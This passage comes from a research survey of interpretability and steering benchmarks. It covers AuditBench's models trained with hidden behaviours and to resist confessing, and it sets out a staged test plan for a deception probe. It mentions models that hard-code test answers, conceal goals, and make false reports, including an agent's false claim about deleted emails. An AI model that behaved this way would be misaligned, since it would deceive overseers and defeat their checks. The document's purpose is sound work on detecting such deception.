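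Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and keeping users in a conversation unnecessarily, suffered most, with declines of up to 76 percent. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25 percent to the right in one model and 28 percent to the left in another. Average entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 percent, but it would be premature to conclude that steering leaves reasoning intact, because the main reasoning tests were multiple choice and Raj had found losses in school mathematics after steering. The ranking of methods was similar in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is modest evidence for transfer between sizes.

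*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets each method's strength once, on separate data, and keeps it fixed for all later tests. A method must then pass three gates, whose thresholds are also fixed in advance. It has to control the target behaviour, preserve general abilities, and keep working when the prompt changes. The reported gate results for refusal cover two methods on four models, and all eight combinations failed the first gate, control of the target behaviour.

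Fixing the settings is a good idea, but these thresholds should be revised. One method raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on the refusal questions from 32 to 74 percent and still failed the first gate. Like a test that every method passes, a gate that every method fails doesn't help distinguish between them.

The third gate divides the score on altered prompts by the original score and uses the worst case. For all eight combinations, the worst case was Base64, an encoding that turns text into seemingly random letters and digits. The scores there were between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give, so the models probably couldn't read the questions. The only combination that passed had the lowest original score, and so the least room to fall (0.48 / 0.58 = 0.83). Another combination on the same model failed (0.46 / 0.64 = 0.72). A test suite could avoid this problem by first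 checking that the unsteered model can do the altered task.

### Discovering hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic of the suites. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There are four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to confess.

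Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged one of the guesses correct. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool had a helper model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent without reading any activations.

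Tools that use the model's internals helped on some models but not on others. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, success was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the same tools than with ordinary chat. Someone who tested only the easier models would have concluded that the tools were worth using.

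A tool can also find useful evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. Steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 percent because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering did well in scenarios that always contained a real mistake to disclose, so false confessions could easily have gone unnoticed.

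The suites leave different gaps:

| Suite | What it scores | Largest model | Free text? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIB | Finding circuits and variables | 8 billion | No | Long answers and behaviours such as deception |
| SAEBench | Quality of SAEs | 9 billion | No | Methods other than SAEs |
| InterpBench | Recovering a known circuit | Very small | No | Realistic models |
| SteeringSafety | Target effects and side effects | 8 billion | Partly | Comparison with prompting |
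| FaithSteer-BENCH | Steering at one fixed strength | 13 billion | No | Written answers |
| AuditBench | Discovering hidden behaviour | 70 billion | Yes | Behaviour that nobody trained deliberately |

### Requirements

A suite that tests for transfer would need the following:

- **Unseen families of concept.** New examples of a familiar lie are too easy. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors did far worse on new types, so the suite should keep whole types out of training, as Liars' Bench makes possible.
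- **Free text as well as labels.** Steering can change a multiple-choice answer and leave written answers alone, or the reverse. SteerEval also shows that broad and exact targets need separate scores.
- **Strong simple rivals.** These include prompting, word counts and a language model that reads the transcript. AxBench and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* are useful largely because they include prompting.
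- **Inputs that separate meaning from wording.** The same sentence should appear as a lie in one context and as an honest statement in another.
- **Several model sizes.** Researchers should rebuild the tool for each model by the same written procedure, with the same budget for tuning, because a fixed layer or strength may suit only one of them.
- **Thresholds fixed in advance.** A high AUROC is little help if nobody can choose a usable threshold without seeing the test labels.
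- **Causal tests for causal claims.** As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, probes detect correlations, so a claim that the model uses a representation needs an intervention as well.
- **A known margin of error.** Chanin's audit shows that a suite should publish how much its own scores vary when nothing about the method has changed.

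### A specification for a deception probe

Suppose a team has built a probe to flag lies by a 30-billion-parameter chat model for human review. Before testing, the team writes down its claim that the probe detects statements the model represents as false. Misleading replies made entirely of true statements fall outside this claim, so the team will report results on them separately. The team doesn't claim that the probe's direction causes lying, so it doesn't need a causal test.

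The probe is trained on true and false statements about geography and history. The honest answer follows the user's instructions in half the cases and goes against them in the other half, so the probe can't succeed by detecting obedience. The table gives the test plan. Its pass marks are illustrative, and a real team would choose them based on how much harm a missed lie and a false alarm would each do.

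| Stage | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sentiment | Train the same kind of probe on SST-2 and test it on IMDB | 85% accuracy |
| 2. Honest replies | Score 3,000 new honest replies at a fixed threshold | No false alarms |
| 3. New domains | 200 lies about medicine and law | Catch 80%, and more than a word-count classifier |
| 4. New types of lie | 200 each of concealed mistakes, pretended ignorance and false reports by agents | Catch 50% of every type |
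| 5. Trained model organisms | Models that learned to lie in at least two different ways | Catch 50% in each group |
| 6. Other models | Repeat stages 2 to 5 on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | The same marks |

Sentiment classification appears only in the first stage, which takes an afternoon. If a method fails there, the code probably has a bug. Passing does not count toward the results of later stages.

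For stage 2, the team sets the threshold just above the highest score among 10,000 honest replies, then freezes it and scores 3,000 new ones from the same sources. If the probe raises no false alarms, the team can calculate how high the true false positive rate p could still be. The chance of no false alarms in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This equals 5 percent when pn = ln 20, or about 3. The 95 percent upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.1 percent.

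If all 13,000 honest replies really come from the same sources, the team has a 77 percent chance of passing. The highest score is equally likely to belong to any of the replies, so the chance that it is among the first 10,000, and that no new reply exceeds the threshold, is 10,000 / 13,000. A single false alarm would raise the upper limit to 0.16 percent, and the team would have needed about 4,750 replies to keep it at 0.1 percent. The team can't fix a failure by adjusting the threshold and retesting on the same 3,000 replies.

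The rule applies only to cases like those in the sample, and 16 turns from one conversation don't count as 16 independent cases. If 60 of the 3,000 replies are fiction, finding no false alarms among them only limits the rate for fiction to about 5 percent, and earlier deception probes often raised false alarms on fiction. Labeling errors can also make a good probe seem to fail. If one reply in 1,000 labeled honest is really a lie, the sample contains about three lies, and a probe that correctly flags them will appear to raise false alarms. People should check the flagged replies mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which ones the probe flagged.

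At stage 3, some lies should have honest counterparts with identical wording. At stage 4, the team must report the detection rate for each type of lie separately. A probe that detects 95, 90 and 10 percent of three types of lies averages 65 percent but misses almost all of the third type. With 200 lies of each type, a measured rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points.

Stage 5 needs model organisms whose beliefs someone has checked independently, as Cooney and colleagues did. It also needs control models with similar fine-tuning that learned a harmless habit, because otherwise a probe might detect the fine-tuning itself. On Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, neither the Apollo probe nor the Did-You-Lie probe would pass, even with a threshold that allows ten times as many false alarms.

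The suite also runs the same tests on a language model that reads the transcript. Suppose this judge catches 120 of 200 lies and the probe catches 100, including 80 that the judge also catches. The probe catches fewer lies, but using both raises detection from the judge's 60 percent to 70 percent. The combined system may raise more false alarms than either detector alone, so it has to go through stage 2 again.

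### Cost, access and doubtful labels

Realistic tests take a lot of computing. AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools, which required 56 × 16 × 13 = 11,648 investigations. At 25,000 tokens each, the investigator alone generated about 290 million tokens. SAEBench takes about two hours per SAE on one graphics card, after two and a half hours of preparation. Testing in stages reduces the computing needed, because a probe that fails on honest replies doesn't need to be run on the model organisms. However, a small early test can reject a good method, so its pass mark should be lenient.

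Checking other people's work also takes time. When Bai and colleagues examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them by AI agents, human experts spent 2.2 hours on each. Over 90 percent of the pieces had at least one reproducibility failure, often because the code didn't run properly. This is a good reason for a test suite to run submitted code itself, although the figure isn't the failure rate for published papers.

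A company with a closed model could run a submitted procedure on it and publish only the scores, much as MIB scores submissions on data that researchers can't see. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the test fairly, unless an independent evaluator had access to the model.

Language models, which make mistakes, judge the results in AuditBench and many of those in SteeringSafety. Suppose a judge gets 5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures wrong. True success rates of 20 and 60 percent would appear as 23 and 59 percent, so the better method would still rank higher. Errors that favour one method are more serious, for example if a judge gives higher scores to text from its own model family. Where possible, the suite should use outcomes that can be checked against a record, such as whether an agent deleted a file. Elsewhere, people should check a sample of verdicts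 for every method.

Model organisms may not resemble models that develop faults on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make their models unusually easy to audit. Training organisms with several methods doesn't remove this doubt, but it shows how much a result depends on the choice of organism. In AuditBench, that choice determined whether tools that use model internals helped at all.

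Any suite may also become saturated. Private test data slows this down, and organisers can add harder cases, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by training models more strongly not to confess. A stage that every serious method passes can stay in the suite as a check for bugs, as long as nobody uses it to rank methods.

### Testing on the target task

A more radical answer is to skip most of these stages. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for "pragmatic" interpretability. They recommended starting from a practical problem, measuring progress on a task close to it, and trying simple methods before elaborate ones.

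Google's probes for Gemini support this view, since the plain attention probe's weakness showed up only when it was tested directly on long prompts. Practical tests also fit what many researchers want. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

The main objection is that some targets have no labelled examples. Google's experts could write requests for help with cyberattacks, but nobody has a collection of confirmed cases in which a frontier model developed a secret goal during ordinary training and hid it. Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, have written about the shortage of trustworthy examples of deception. For such targets, even a pragmatic researcher has to use a stand-in, and needs evidence that the results carry over to the real target.

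A direct test may also be too narrow. A probe that detects cyberattack requests well may do badly on requests about biological weapons, and researchers can't tell why from its score. Tests on unseen types of concept give some warning of this problem, and tests on models with known circuits can help locate a fault in the method.

When labelled examples of the target exist, testing on them should take priority over any general suite. For deception, the closest available examples are false reports by agents, such as Gemini's claim about the deleted emails, which nobody trained it to make. These are better evidence than instructed lies about geography, but they don't establish whether the model meant to deceive, and they don't cover hidden goals.
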